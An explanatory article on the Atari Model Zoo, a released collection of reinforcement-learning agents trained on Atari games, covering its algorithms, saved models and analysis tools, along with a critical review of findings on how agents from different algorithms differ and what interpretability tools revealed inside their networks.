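# The Atari Model Zoo: Uber AI Labs' release of trained game-playing agents for study

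## What is the Atari Model Zoo, and what did it release?

The Atari Model Zoo, or Atari Zoo, is a public collection of neural networks trained to play Atari 2600 video games, together with software for loading, comparing and visualizing them. Uber AI Labs, the ride-hailing company's AI research group, made it with collaborators at Google Brain and OpenAI. Each network learned one game with one training algorithm. Because the zoo covers the same games for every algorithm, researchers can compare how the networks behave as well as how many points they score.

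*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Petroski Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the zoo to other researchers. The version posted in December 2018 had ten authors and covered six algorithms. The team presented the work at that year's deep reinforcement learning workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and Uber's engineering site published a post about it, *Creating a Zoo of Atari-Playing Agents*, on 9 January 2019. In May 2019 the team revised the paper for IJCAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. The version published there added an eleventh author, Jiale Zhi, and a seventh algorithm, IMPALA. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Uber, Pablo Samuel Castro and Marc Bellemare were at Google Brain, and Ludwig Schubert was at OpenAI.

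### Agents, games and algorithms

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation and a reward at each step and chooses an action. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much total reward as it can. The agents in the zoo are neural networks that take in the game screen and output the next move. The rule a network computes for choosing actions based on what the agent sees is called its policy.

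The games come from the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). (The zoo's paper calls it the Atari Learning Environment.) The ALE is a test suite built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It turns each game into a standard learning problem. The observation is a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, the action is one of 18 combinations of joystick and button, and the reward is usually the change in score since the previous frame. The console has only 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory, and the ALE gives researchers access to all of it. The games vary widely in what they demand of a player. Uber contrasts Pong, which is simple, with Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine and has to manage its oxygen while shooting fish for points, and with Montezuma's Revenge,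 where the player must explore a large area before earning any points.

Three families of algorithm trained the agents, including value-based and policy-gradient methods. Value-based methods learn to predict how much future score each possible action should bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. Rainbow and Ape-X both build on DQN (deep Q-network). Rainbow adds several improvements, and Ape-X gathers experience from hundreds of parallel players. Policy-gradient methods, here A2C and IMPALA, adjust the policy directly by calculating which small change to the network's weights would raise the expected score, then making that change.

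Instead of using that calculation, evolutionary methods add random noise to the weights of many copies of a network, let every copy play, and favour the changes that scored well. ES (evolution strategies) shifts one central set of weights towards the successful changes, while GA (a genetic algorithm) keeps the best copies as parents for the next round. Petroski Such and colleagues acknowledge that some definitions of reinforcement learning leave out evolutionary methods, but they included ES and GA to help show how this kind of search differs from more traditional reinforcement learning.

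### Why build a zoo

The idea of a "model zoo" comes from machine vision, where training a large network can take weeks, so researchers routinely download one that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task. Few people have a practical use for a network that plays Zaxxon, and Petroski Such and colleagues give this as one reason why releases of trained Atari agents were rare. They argue for releasing the agents anyway so that researchers can study what the agents have learned. Most work on the ALE had tried to raise scores, and very little had compared algorithms on anything else. The paper attributes this to three practical obstacles, which it calls sources of friction.

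Training agents on Atari games takes a lot of computing. There are more than 50 games, and because chance plays a large part in learning, judging an algorithm fairly requires several runs on each. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) report in *Dopamine*, the paper on Google's own reinforcement learning software, that DQN trains on Pong at around 800 frames per second on a single Tesla P100 graphics processor. Their standard run of about 200 million frames would therefore take nearly three days. At that speed, testing one algorithm with three runs on each of 55 games would keep the processor busy for well over a year. Uber adds that laboratories nearly always threw the trained networks away afterwards, so the next group had to repeat the training or stay out of the field. Preferred Networks, a company that released its own visualization tool, said the zoo allowed researchers without much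 computing power to take part.

Incompatible formats are another obstacle. Research groups write their algorithms and save their results in different ways, and few saved networks are easy to load again. Scores are the only thing everybody publishes, so people compare scores, a choice Uber calls "a matter of convenience and not science".

The remaining obstacle was that each group had to write its own analysis code from scratch. Such code includes tools like t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions, usually with similar items close together, and activation maximization, which creates an artificial image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible.

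Besides the practical complaints, Uber made an argument about safety. It was interested in reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and food-delivery recommendations, and held that people need to understand such agents well enough to have grounds for trusting them before using them in "sensitive real-world situations". The post raises questions that a score leaves open, such as whether an agent copes with slight variations in its task, whether it does what its designers intended or has found a loophole in the reward, and whether it takes risks or avoids them. The paper discusses safety more briefly, referring to understanding the algorithms "both to improve them and to use them safely". Neither text explains how a finding about a Seaquest player would carry over to a car. The argument therefore supports using Atari as a convenient place to develop methods of inspecting agents more than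 it supports drawing lessons from a particular game.

### Seven algorithms, nearly one network

The IJCAI version of the paper describes agents for 55 games. Each algorithm has at least three independent runs on each game, each starting from different random weights. The team trained the agents for five of the algorithms and imported those for the other two from Dopamine.

| Algorithm | Family | Origin | Scale of training |
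|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Policy-gradient | Zoo team | 20 parallel workers, 400 million frames |
| IMPALA | Policy-gradient | Zoo team | 25 actors |
| Ape-X | Value-based | Zoo team | 384 actors |
| ES | Evolutionary | Zoo team | Population of 5,000 |
| GA | Evolutionary | Zoo team | Population of 1,000, of which the best 20 become parents |
| DQN | Value-based | Dopamine | About 200 million frames |
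| Rainbow | Value-based | Dopamine | About 200 million frames |

An actor, or worker, is a parallel copy of the agent that plays to collect experience. A population is the number of altered networks that an evolutionary method tests in one round.

The zoo itself includes at least 825 training runs (5 algorithms × 55 games × 3 runs), or 1,155 with the two imported algorithms. Castro and Bellemare (2018), in *Introducing a New Framework for Flexible and Reproducible Reinforcement Learning Research*, equate a million frames with four and a half hours of play at normal speed. By that measure, a single A2C agent played for 75 days, and the 165 A2C runs together come to about 34 years. This much play is possible only because the emulator runs much faster than the console did.

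Comparing algorithms means little if their networks also differ in design, so Petroski Such and colleagues tried to keep as much constant as possible. Every agent uses the basic network that Mnih and colleagues published with DQN in 2015. Its input is a stack of the four most recent frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Several frames are necessary because a single image of Pong, for instance, does not show which way the ball is moving. The input passes through three convolutional layers, which slide small filters across it to detect patterns. The filters measure 8 by 8 pixels in the first layer, 4 by 4 in the second and 3 by 3 in the third. A fully connected layer combines the results and, in the plain version of the design, feeds an output layer with one neuron for each action the game allows.

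Some algorithms cannot work with exactly this design, and the differences all come after the convolutional layers:

- A2C and IMPALA have an additional output that estimates how much future score the current situation promises, whatever the agent does next.
- Ape-X splits the fully connected part into two streams, an arrangement known as a dueling network. One stream estimates the value of the situation and the other the advantage of each action over that baseline.
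- Rainbow uses a technique called C51. Where DQN predicts a single number for each action, C51 spreads its prediction over 51 possible values, each with a probability.

So the convolutional layers are the safest place to compare networks trained with different algorithms, and a difference in later layers may come from the networks' design as much as from their learning.

The training conditions match less well than the networks do, mainly because the zoo imported its DQN and Rainbow agents from Dopamine, the framework in which Castro and colleagues had trained four agents on 60 games, five times each. Dopamine's Rainbow is a simplified version that keeps the three components earlier work had found most important and drops three others, including the dueling network. By default, Dopamine also has the emulator repeat the agent's previous action, with a probability of 25 per cent, instead of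 the one it has just chosen. These "sticky actions" prevent an agent from succeeding by memorizing a fixed sequence of moves, and they usually lower scores. Petroski Such and colleagues don't list them in the settings for their own five algorithms. A smaller mismatch is that IMPALA's training treated each lost life as the end of a game, whereas Dopamine's default is to play on until the game is over. The Dopamine agents also saw about half as many frames as A2C did. Any difference between DQN or Rainbow and the rest of the zoo could be partly due to these conditions.

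### Frozen models

Most releases of trained networks contain only the finished product. The zoo's team saved its networks at regular intervals during training (every 4 million frames for A2C) and afterwards picked out the snapshots that best fitted a list of criteria. These are the frozen models: networks with their weights fixed, ready to load and run. For each run of an algorithm that the team trained itself, the criteria are:

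- the untrained network, with its random starting weights
- the network after one, two, four, six and ten hours of training
- the network after 400 million and after 1 billion game frames
- the network when it reached human-level score, if it ever did
- the final network

That makes at most ten models per run, and many runs must have fewer distinct ones. For example, A2C stopped at 400 million frames, so it has no billion-frame model, and its 400-million-frame and final models are the same or nearly the same network. The researchers archived the original snapshots so they could add further criteria if users asked for them.

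The list lets a researcher choose what to hold equal when comparing agents. Suppose the question is whether Rainbow and DQN represent a game differently inside their networks. Rainbow usually scores higher. If its final network contains, say, a neuron that tracks an object on the screen, and DQN's does not, the cause might be the Rainbow algorithm. It might equally be that any agent playing at Rainbow's level needs such a neuron, and DQN never reached that level. Comparing DQN's final network with an earlier Rainbow snapshot that scores about the same would separate the two explanations.

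Comparing agents after equal training time is different from comparing them after equal experience. Ape-X uses 384 actors, which together play far more frames in an hour than one player could, so two networks trained for the same number of hours may have trained on very different amounts of play.

The Atari Model Zoo paper gives the example of comparing Rainbow and DQN at equal score, but the zoo doesn't support that comparison. Both algorithms' models came from Dopamine, and the zoo has only final models from that source, probably because Dopamine deletes old snapshots as it runs and keeps only those from the last few iterations. A comparison at equal score is possible between algorithms that the team trained itself, such as A2C and Ape-X, on games where both reached human level.

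### Recorded play and the code to load it

After training, the team ran every frozen model in its game for 2,500 steps and stored a recording, called a rollout. At the usual four game frames per step, each rollout covers a little under three minutes of play. It contains the raw colour frames, the processed grey observations, the activity of the network's hidden layers, and the RAM state (the contents of the console's 1,024 bits of memory) at each step. The RAM state is useful for comparing agents because it describes the game situation in the same format for all of them, whereas hidden layers differ between networks, even between two runs of the same algorithm.

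Researchers can do much of their analysis from the recordings, without an emulator or powerful hardware. Petroski Such and colleagues also saw other uses for the recordings, such as teaching a new agent by demonstration or training a network to predict how a game will unfold. The team released its training logs in a common format so that others could compare learning curves.

Loading a model takes very little code. The instructions in Uber Research's *Atari Zoo*, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, identify a model by four things: the algorithm, the game, the number of the run and a tag for the snapshot. In condensed form, and after importing the package, the example for the final network of one A2C run on Zaxxon looks like this:

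```
m = MakeAtariModel("a2c", "ZaxxonNoFrameskip-v4", 1, "final")()
ram = m.get_ram()
```

With the Atari Model Zoo's software package, one line of code fetches a model and another returns the memory states from its recorded game. Similar calls return the frames and the observations. Other functions return the network's weights, play new games, or make a video that shows an agent playing alongside its neural activity. The package also connects the models to Lucid, an existing library for visualizing neurons. For people who did not want to install anything, Uber provided a notebook that runs in a browser and web pages for watching the agents and exploring their activations.

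### Were the IMPALA models ever public?

The paper and the release give different counts of the algorithms in the zoo. In January 2019, Uber said the team hoped to add IMPALA. By May, the revised paper listed it among the five algorithms trained for the zoo. The supplement includes a full table of IMPALA's settings and a link to the code the team based its version on, which is fair evidence that the training took place. But on the GitHub page, Uber Research writes that the team trained four algorithms and took two more from Dopamine, for a total of six, the same number as in December 2018.

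The page may be out of date, but it cites the IJCAI paper, so somebody edited it after the revision. Neither the post nor the GitHub page announces an IMPALA download. Most likely, the team trained IMPALA for the conference version and never added the models to the public collection, though the files could have been there without being documented. Someone planning a study around the zoo should count on six algorithms, with A2C as the only policy-gradient method. On that count, the team itself contributed at least 660 training runs to the public release, not 825.

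## How do agents trained by different algorithms differ?

Two differences stand out in Petroski Such and colleagues' comparisons of the zoo's agents. Networks trained by gradient-based methods (value-based and policy-gradient algorithms) usually develop orderly first-layer weights that favour the most recent frame, unlike networks trained by evolution. Agents also play Seaquest differently depending on the algorithm, though A2C, a policy-gradient method, plays much like the two evolutionary ones. The team trained a classifier to identify algorithms from single frames and tested how well agents cope with noise, but those results are harder to interpret.

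### First-layer weights

It is usually hard to tell what a network has learned by looking at its weights. The first layer is an exception because its weights connect directly to the screen and can be displayed as small images. Each filter has an 8 by 8 patch of weights for each of the four input frames, and the patches show the pattern of light and dark that the filter responds to most strongly. Networks that classify photographs nearly always develop filters that respond to edges.

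A2C, Ape-X, DQN and Rainbow often produced filters with visible spatial structure. Some resembled edge detectors, though they were never as crisp as those in networks trained on photographs, perhaps because Atari graphics are simple. The ES and GA filters looked irregular even in games where those agents scored about as well as the others. Structure also depended on whether an agent had learned anything. DQN and A2C often failed to learn Venture, and their filters for that game looked random too.

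In the gradient-based networks, the same pattern tended to repeat across the four frames and to fade in the older ones. To measure the fading, let *m*₀ be the average absolute size of the first-layer weights on the present frame, and *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ the averages for the three earlier frames. The past-to-present ratio is then

$$R = \frac{(m_1 + m_2 + m_3)/3}{m_0}$$

A ratio of 1 means past and present frames have equally strong connections, and a lower ratio means the present has stronger ones. Averaged over games and runs, the past weights were weaker than the present ones for all four gradient-based algorithms. For ES and GA, there was no clear difference between the two. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, seems unlikely to explain the weaker past weights, because ES also uses a penalty of this kind.

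Large weights don't prove that an agent uses a frame, so the team checked the ratio against a measure based on behaviour. In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) trained DQN agents on 49 games and recorded 10,000 games by each. They then estimated how much an observer who already knew the current frame would learn about the agent's next action from the previous step, and from the steps before that. This quantity, called conditional mutual information, is zero if the earlier steps add nothing. To check whether each estimate could be due to chance, they compared it with 100 others in which they had replaced the agent's actions with random draws.

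Petroski Such and colleagues ranked 55 games by the ratio in DQN's networks, with the games where past frames had the strongest weights first. Dann and colleagues had found that DQN uses memory in eight games. Counting only games that both teams had studied, those eight included three of the top four in the ranking and six of the top twelve. Twelve games picked at random from 49 would include about two of the eight on average, and six or more only about once in 700 tries. That is good agreement for such a crude measure, even if the team chose the cut-offs after seeing the ranking.

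The check covers only DQN, though, and the surprising claim is about ES and GA, for which the ratio might mean less. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) describes the genetic algorithm that the zoo uses. The algorithm adds random noise with the same spread to each of the network's more than four million weights, so the noise enlarges the weights on all four frames equally. If evolution leaves most first-layer weights close to random, the ratio will be near 1 whichever frames the agent relies on. A more direct test would be to blank out the three older frames and see whether the score falls.

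ES is hard to classify. Such and colleagues counted it as gradient-based in 2017 because it uses the scores of many altered networks to estimate which direction of change would raise the score. But the first layers of ES networks look like those of GA networks, and GA doesn't estimate a gradient. How the first layers look seems to depend on whether an algorithm calculates a separate correction for each weight, as the four gradient-based methods do, or only tries random changes to the whole network.

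### Playing styles in Seaquest

The zoo's software can arrange video recordings in a grid, with a column for each algorithm and a row for each independent run. In the Seaquest grid, all three runs of A2C, ES and GA end up with the submarine diving to the bottom and shooting fish until its oxygen runs out. The value-based agents (DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X) play in more sophisticated ways. Ape-X, for example, surfaces to refill its oxygen.

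Diving and shooting is a local optimum, a strategy that scores worse than the best one but better than any similar strategy. A submarine that surfaces loses shooting time but gains oxygen it will need later, and an agent that has only half learned to surface loses points without getting the benefit. Petroski Such and colleagues suggest that algorithms that search directly for a high-scoring policy often get stuck in local optima, and that learning the value of each action in each situation can avoid this. They also conclude from A2C that networks that differ internally can behave alike, since its first-layer weights resemble those of the value-based agents but it plays like ES and GA.

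The videos are better evidence of what these particular agents do than of how families of algorithms differ. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) had already reported ES agents that sink, shoot and never surface in Seaquest, for a median score of 960. But the OpenAI team that introduced this version of ES had avoided this local optimum by using different hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. The zoo's ES settings are similar to those of Conti and colleagues, so its ES agents may have failed as much because of their settings as because of the kind of algorithm that trained them.

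Petroski Such and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in a map of the console's memory. They took the RAM states from recordings of several algorithms and reduced each state's 1,024 bits to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of bits that vary most. They then mapped the states with t-SNE, using 3,000 iterations and a perplexity of 30 (roughly the number of neighbours the method tries to keep close to each point). All the agents share one map, so nearby dots represent similar game situations, whichever algorithm produced them. A2C and ES cover largely the same areas of the Seaquest map, while Ape-X occupies a distinct part.

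A t-SNE map preserves neighbourhoods but distorts almost everything else. The distance between two clusters doesn't measure how different they are, and a cluster's size and density don't reliably show how varied its contents are. Two agents with the same style could also form separate strands, because thirty steps of play last only two seconds and a point's 30 nearest neighbours may all come from the same few moments of one recording. Memory also holds the score, so an agent with a much higher score will be in different memory states even when its submarine is in a familiar position.

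The overlap between A2C and ES is therefore more informative than the gap between them and Ape-X. But it shows only that the agents reach similar situations, not that they would choose the same actions there. The videos are a better source for comparing their actions.

### Guessing the algorithm from one frame

If different algorithms produce different styles of play, their agents should reach distinguishable scenes. For each game, the team trained a small image classifier to predict from a single greyscale frame which algorithm had trained the agent. The classifier had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The data were 2,501 frames from each trained model, with 20 per cent set aside for testing.

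The team reports the results as F1 scores. For a given algorithm, say A2C, precision is the share of frames labelled "A2C" that really came from A2C, and recall is the share of A2C's frames that the classifier labelled correctly. F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The mean F1 for a game is the plain average over all the algorithms. These are the means in the December 2018 version of the paper, which compared six algorithms:

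| Mean F1 | Games |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Amidar, Asteroids, Venture, Zaxxon |
| 0.92 to 0.94 | Asterix, Enduro, Frostbite, Kangaroo |
| 0.90 | Gravitar |
| 0.86 | Assault, Seaquest |
| 0.70 | Atlantis |
| 0.05 | Skiing |

In the 2019 revision, which added IMPALA, the classifier's mean scores range from 0.73 for Atlantis to 0.96. This is far better than random guessing, which would score about 0.17 with six equally common algorithms and 0.14 with seven. The classifier's mistakes are also consistent with the videos. In Seaquest it most often confuses A2C, ES and GA with one another, and the team found a similar pattern across the other games.

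These scores may still be too high because of how the team divided the data. Petroski Such and colleagues describe setting aside a fifth of the frames, but they don't mention keeping whole runs out of training. Consecutive frames in a recording are nearly identical, and if the split was random, about 96 per cent of the test frames had at least one adjacent frame in the training data. The classifier could then have scored well by recognizing particular recordings, without learning anything that A2C agents have in common. It could also have relied on the score shown on the screen. A better test would be to train the classifier on two runs of each algorithm and test it on the third.

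The Seaquest results give some reason to suspect such a problem. In the 2018 version, three of the six algorithms (A2C, ES and GA) produced agents that appear to use the same strategy, yet the classifier's mean F1 was 0.86. Either these agents play less alike than the videos suggest, or the classifier used clues that have little to do with style. The pattern of its mistakes is more trustworthy than its scores, since leaked frames would make every algorithm easier to identify but wouldn't obviously make the classifier confuse these three with one another.

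Skiing is odder still, with a mean F1 of 0.05 in 2018 and 0.90 in the 2019 revision. In 2018 the team concluded that it was "a particularly idiosyncratic game". Neither version explains the change, but the classifier for Skiing probably failed to train in 2018 and trained properly in 2019. A score of 0.05 is well below random guessing, but a classifier would get it by giving the same answer for every frame. With six equally common algorithms, its F1 would be 0.29 for the one it always named and 0 for the other five, an average of 0.05. If so, we can't learn anything about Skiing or the agents that play it from the original result.

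### Noise in the screen and in the weights

An agent that copes only with the exact images it trained on would be of little use outside its game. To see how sensitive the agents are, the team added random noise of increasing strength to the four input frames and recorded how far the scores fell. They averaged the results over three runs and the 13 games of the analysis subset, and measured scores on a scale where zero represents random play. (Some of the revised plots leave out three of the games.)

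Agents trained by algorithms that search directly for a policy (A2C, ES and GA in the first version) lost a smaller share of their best scores to noise than value-based agents did. But the value-based agents scored higher to begin with. If noise cuts one agent from 10,000 points to 5,000 and another from 1,000 to 900, the second loses a far smaller share but is still the worse player. Petroski Such and colleagues concede that this confounds the comparison, and in 2018 they proposed repeating it with the snapshots saved when agents reached human-level scores.

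In Seaquest, a weak strategy can look robust to noise. To surface at the right moment, an agent must notice that its oxygen is low, and noise can hide the signs. Staying at the bottom and firing requires much less information from the screen, and noise would not hurt the score of an agent that ignored the screen entirely.

A second test added noise to the convolutional weights, the part of the network that all the algorithms share. The team expected ES and GA to do well because they train by randomly changing the weights. ES uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, and GA uses noise a tenth as large. But in 2018 the team saw no clear trend, and in 2019, with IMPALA included, they reported a tentative advantage for policy-gradient methods.

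The evidence for that advantage comes from two algorithms, A2C and IMPALA, and the advantage appeared when the team added IMPALA. The size of the weights may also matter, because the same amount of noise does more damage to a network with small weights, and the description of the test doesn't mention scaling the noise to each network. The failed prediction about evolution is the more useful result, though three runs per game are too few to be conclusive.

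### Few runs, selected games and different rules

Three runs can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. An algorithm that got stuck in only 60 per cent of its Seaquest runs would still get stuck in all three about one time in five. Scores also vary widely between runs. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) reports that DQN's average score over five Seaquest runs was 1,486 after 200 million frames, with a standard deviation of 741. Such and colleagues (2017) ran GA five times per game and called their game-by-game comparisons preliminary because they had too few runs to test for significant differences.

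Petroski Such and colleagues describe the 13 games as representative, but they inherited the list from that 2017 study, which had chosen nine of the games because of how ES performs on them. ES does well on Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Venture and Zaxxon, and badly on Amidar, Enduro, Skiing and Seaquest. The other four (Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis) came from the start of the alphabet. A list chosen this way exaggerates the contrast between ES and other methods, and averages over it are weak evidence about Atari games in general. The zoo's main example of ES getting stuck also comes from a game selected because ES does badly on it.

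The DQN and Rainbow agents imported from Dopamine may have been trained under different rules on sticky actions and lost lives from the rest of the zoo. Machado and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences "undermines the validity of direct comparisons". Castro and colleagues found that in Seaquest, Rainbow beat IQN, another value-based agent, under the inventors' published settings but lost to it under Dopamine's defaults. The defaults change several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change reversed the result.

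Sticky actions are probably not the main problem for DQN. Machado and colleagues found that its average score in Seaquest after 50 million frames was 1,397 without them and 1,431 with them. DQN scored lower with sticky actions in only three of the 60 games they tested (Breakout, Gopher and Pong), none of which is in the analysis subset. The treatment of lost lives may matter more. Castro and colleagues found that it can change scores dramatically, although DQN was less sensitive to it.

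These differences in training cast more doubt on some of the zoo's findings than on others. They can't easily explain the first-layer weights, because the A2C and Ape-X agents, which the zoo's team trained, favour the present frame just as the imported agents do. The Seaquest result is also fairly safe because it doesn't depend on the Dopamine agents. Among the team's own agents, Ape-X avoids the trap that A2C, ES and GA fall into. How lost lives were handled probably doesn't explain the gap between the imported agents and the evolutionary ones either, since Uber's earlier ES and GA experiments also used complete games.

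The difference in training rules is a bigger problem for the classifier, which could identify DQN and Rainbow partly by those rules if they lead agents into different situations. Sticky actions should, if anything, have helped the imported agents in the test with noisy screens, because they made the game less predictable during training. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the rules would require retraining DQN and Rainbow under the same conditions as the rest of the zoo.

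## What did the tools reveal inside the agents' networks?

The main discovery was a neuron in an Ape-X agent's network that tracks the player's submarine in Seaquest. Petroski Such and colleagues examined it with three tools. The results are decent evidence that the neuron responds to the submarine, but they don't show that the agent uses the neuron to decide what to do. Later researchers have tested that kind of claim directly by changing activations inside a game-playing network and measuring how the agent's behaviour changes.

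### The submarine neuron

The zoo's software can make a movie of a network as it plays. The movie shows the game on the left and, on the right from top to bottom, the processed frames, the activations of each layer and the network's outputs. The Uber team took the idea from the Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Jason Yosinski and colleagues created in 2015 for networks that classify photographs. Yosinski's group had found a filter that reliably detected faces, and the Uber team wanted to know whether agents that learn from a game score develop similar high-level features.

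While watching an Ape-X agent play Seaquest, the team noticed that the brightest spot in the third convolutional layer followed the submarine. The "neuron" tracking the submarine is a whole filter, one of 64 in that layer. Each filter tests for one pattern at 49 overlapping positions on the screen, in a 7 by 7 grid, and produces a small map of activations that peaks where the pattern is.

A movie gives only an impression, so the team used a second tool, the image-patch finder. It runs an agent's observations through the network and saves the chosen filter's map for each one. It then sorts the maps by their highest value and traces each peak back to the part of the screen that produced it.

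The size of that part depends on the filters and on their strides, the number of steps a filter moves between one position and the next. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same three convolutional layers and gives their strides as 4, 2 and 1. A first-layer filter sees 8 pixels in each direction. A second-layer filter spans four first-layer positions, which are 4 pixels apart, and a third-layer filter spans three second-layer positions, which are 8 pixels apart:

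$$r_1 = 8, \qquad r_2 = 8 + (4-1)\times 4 = 20, \qquad r_3 = 20 + (3-1)\times 8 = 36$$

The patch is 36 by 36 pixels, about 18 per cent of the 84 by 84 input. It contained the submarine in each of the six observations that excited the neuron most. This is unlikely to be luck, even though the patches overlap. A point near the middle of the screen lies inside 25 of the 49 patches, and six patches chosen at random would all contain it less than 2 per cent of the time. The six observations are weaker evidence if they come from neighbouring moments of play. The patch is also too large to show which of its contents the neuron responds to, since it can include a fish or a torpedo as well as the submarine.

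The third tool, activation maximization, does without the game. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimizer changes the picture. It starts from four frames of random noise and repeatedly adjusts all 28,224 pixel values in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. The team ran it through the Lucid library, with some extra terms to make the images clearer. Written as a formula, the method looks for the input

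$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[a(J_\delta(x))\big] - \lambda_1 \, TV(x) - \lambda_2 \, \lVert x \rVert_1$$

where *a* is the neuron's activation. *J* stands for jitter: at each step it shifts the image by a few random pixels, so the result can't depend on exact alignment. Total variation (*TV*) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and penalizing it makes the image smoother. The last term adds up the pixels' absolute values, which pushes pixels that contribute nothing towards zero. The two λs set the strength of the penalties. For most images the team used jitter alone. For some it added the penalties, and in at least one set it tuned them by hand to improve the picture.

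For the submarine neuron, Uber's post shows an image tiled with blobs that look roughly like the submarine. The tiling makes sense if the optimizer was raising the filter's activation at every position at once. Uber also fed the image back into the network and found high activation across the whole map, which only confirms that the optimization worked.

### Blinking objects, traffic lanes and unreadable images

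The same tools revealed other features in Rainbow networks. In one Seaquest agent, a first-layer filter always peaked at the same place on the screen. Petroski Such and colleagues suggest that later layers could use this peak as a fixed reference point for locating other things. Another first-layer filter responded to things that blink. The paper also calls it an oxygen detector, because both the submarine and its oxygen gauge can flash when the air supply is low. That name is too strong, since the filter covers only 8 by 8 pixels over four frames, which is enough to detect a flicker but provides very little information about what flickered.

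A neuron in Rainbow's third layer is a better candidate. Its artificial image contains objects that blink between frames, and according to the patch finder it responds most when the submarine is blinking and about to explode. Another neuron in that layer had an artificial image that was hard to interpret, but the patch finder showed that the neuron responds most when the submarine nears the surface.

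In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, one neuron in Rainbow's fully connected layer produced an image with what look like traffic lanes. The paper gives this as an example of a network attending to critical features. But Norton points out that pressing "up" on every frame, without using the screen at all, earns about 65 per cent of the best possible reward. The image therefore doesn't show whether the agent dodges the cars or mostly just walks.

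The team also compared output neurons in one DQN and one Rainbow network for Seaquest. Rainbow's image appeared to show the submarine's location and the seabed, while DQN's images were unreadable whether the optimizer raised or lowered the output. The Rainbow neuron gives the probability of a low score, while a DQN output averages over good and bad futures. Because these outputs measure different quantities and each image comes from a single run, the comparison doesn't show that Rainbow understands the game better.

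In ES and GA agents, the team found no neuron as specialized as the submarine neuron, and activity seemed to be spread more widely across the network. This fits the irregular first-layer filters of those agents, but the Seaquest agents are a poor test because an agent that dives to the bottom and shoots until its oxygen runs out has little need to track its submarine's position. A game that evolved agents play well would be a fairer test.

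Good play doesn't require tidy filters. Norton trained Pong agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so only the later layers learned. Two of three such agents averaged 18.4 and 18.7 points out of a possible 21, while the best agents with fully trained networks averaged about 20.5. Random filters evidently preserve enough of the picture for later layers to use. Something similar may be true of the evolved networks, although nobody has shown it.

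Besides single neurons, the software can map the activity of a whole layer with t-SNE, showing each moment of play as a dot. On an A2C agent's map for Seaquest, one cluster corresponds to running out of oxygen. On an Ape-X agent's map, one cluster corresponds to the series of moves the agent makes to surface and refill its tank. These maps can't be compared with each other the way the shared maps of console memory can, because each run learns its own internal code and the axes and distances have no common meaning.

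### Do three tools make a finding?

Uber concedes that each piece of evidence about the submarine neuron would be "anecdotal" on its own, and argues that using several independent tools justifies confidence. The principle is sound, but the tools are less independent than it requires. The movie and the patch finder both display the same filter's activations during play, and only activation maximization uses other inputs. The patch finder sorts the activations, which guards against careless viewing, but if the neuron actually responds to something that always accompanies the submarine, both tools will mislead viewers in the same way.

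That method has worked poorly on game-playing agents. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tried it on an agent for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Beyond the first layer they got "only featureless clouds of color", and changing the jitter, the penalties and the objective made no noticeable difference. They add that others had already shown the method to struggle with Atari agents. Their explanation is that an agent can solve such a game by picking out small configurations of pixels. These shortcuts work on the narrow range of images the game produces but behave unpredictably on any others, including those an optimizer generates. These failures make a recognizable submarine more impressive, but "blobs reminiscent of" a submarine is a generous description, and the people who wrote it already knew what they hoped to see.

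Hilton and colleagues had more success with examples from real play, much like those from the patch finder. They also found that readable features depended on variety in training. Two researchers judged an average of 20 per cent of features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, compared with 84 per cent in agents trained on 100,000. However, the raters could partly guess which agents they were looking at. Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis about variety "highly unproven". If it is right, Atari games should yield few readable neurons, because they change little from one play to the next. The submarine could be an exception because its position varies constantly.

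A bigger worry is that the reported neurons may have been selected because they were easy to interpret. The team had networks for 55 games to choose from, each with 64 filters in the third layer alone, and it reported a handful of neurons. The paper doesn't say how many neurons the team inspected or how many made no sense. The examples show that interpretable neurons exist in at least some networks, but not how common they are.

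### The case against saliency maps

The best-documented warning about reading explanations from pictures of a network concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version that blurs one small region at a time and measures how much the policy changes. The zoo didn't include saliency maps, though its creators hoped somebody would add them.

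*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) first examined how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about agents, making 46 claims in all. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

They then tested three such explanations on A2C agents with the same basic network as the zoo's. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters move objects and change the state of play. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, saliency maps highlight the area around a "tunnel" through the wall. A popular interpretation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel should remain salient wherever it is. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and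 more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern, so whatever the agent had learned was tied to a place on the screen.

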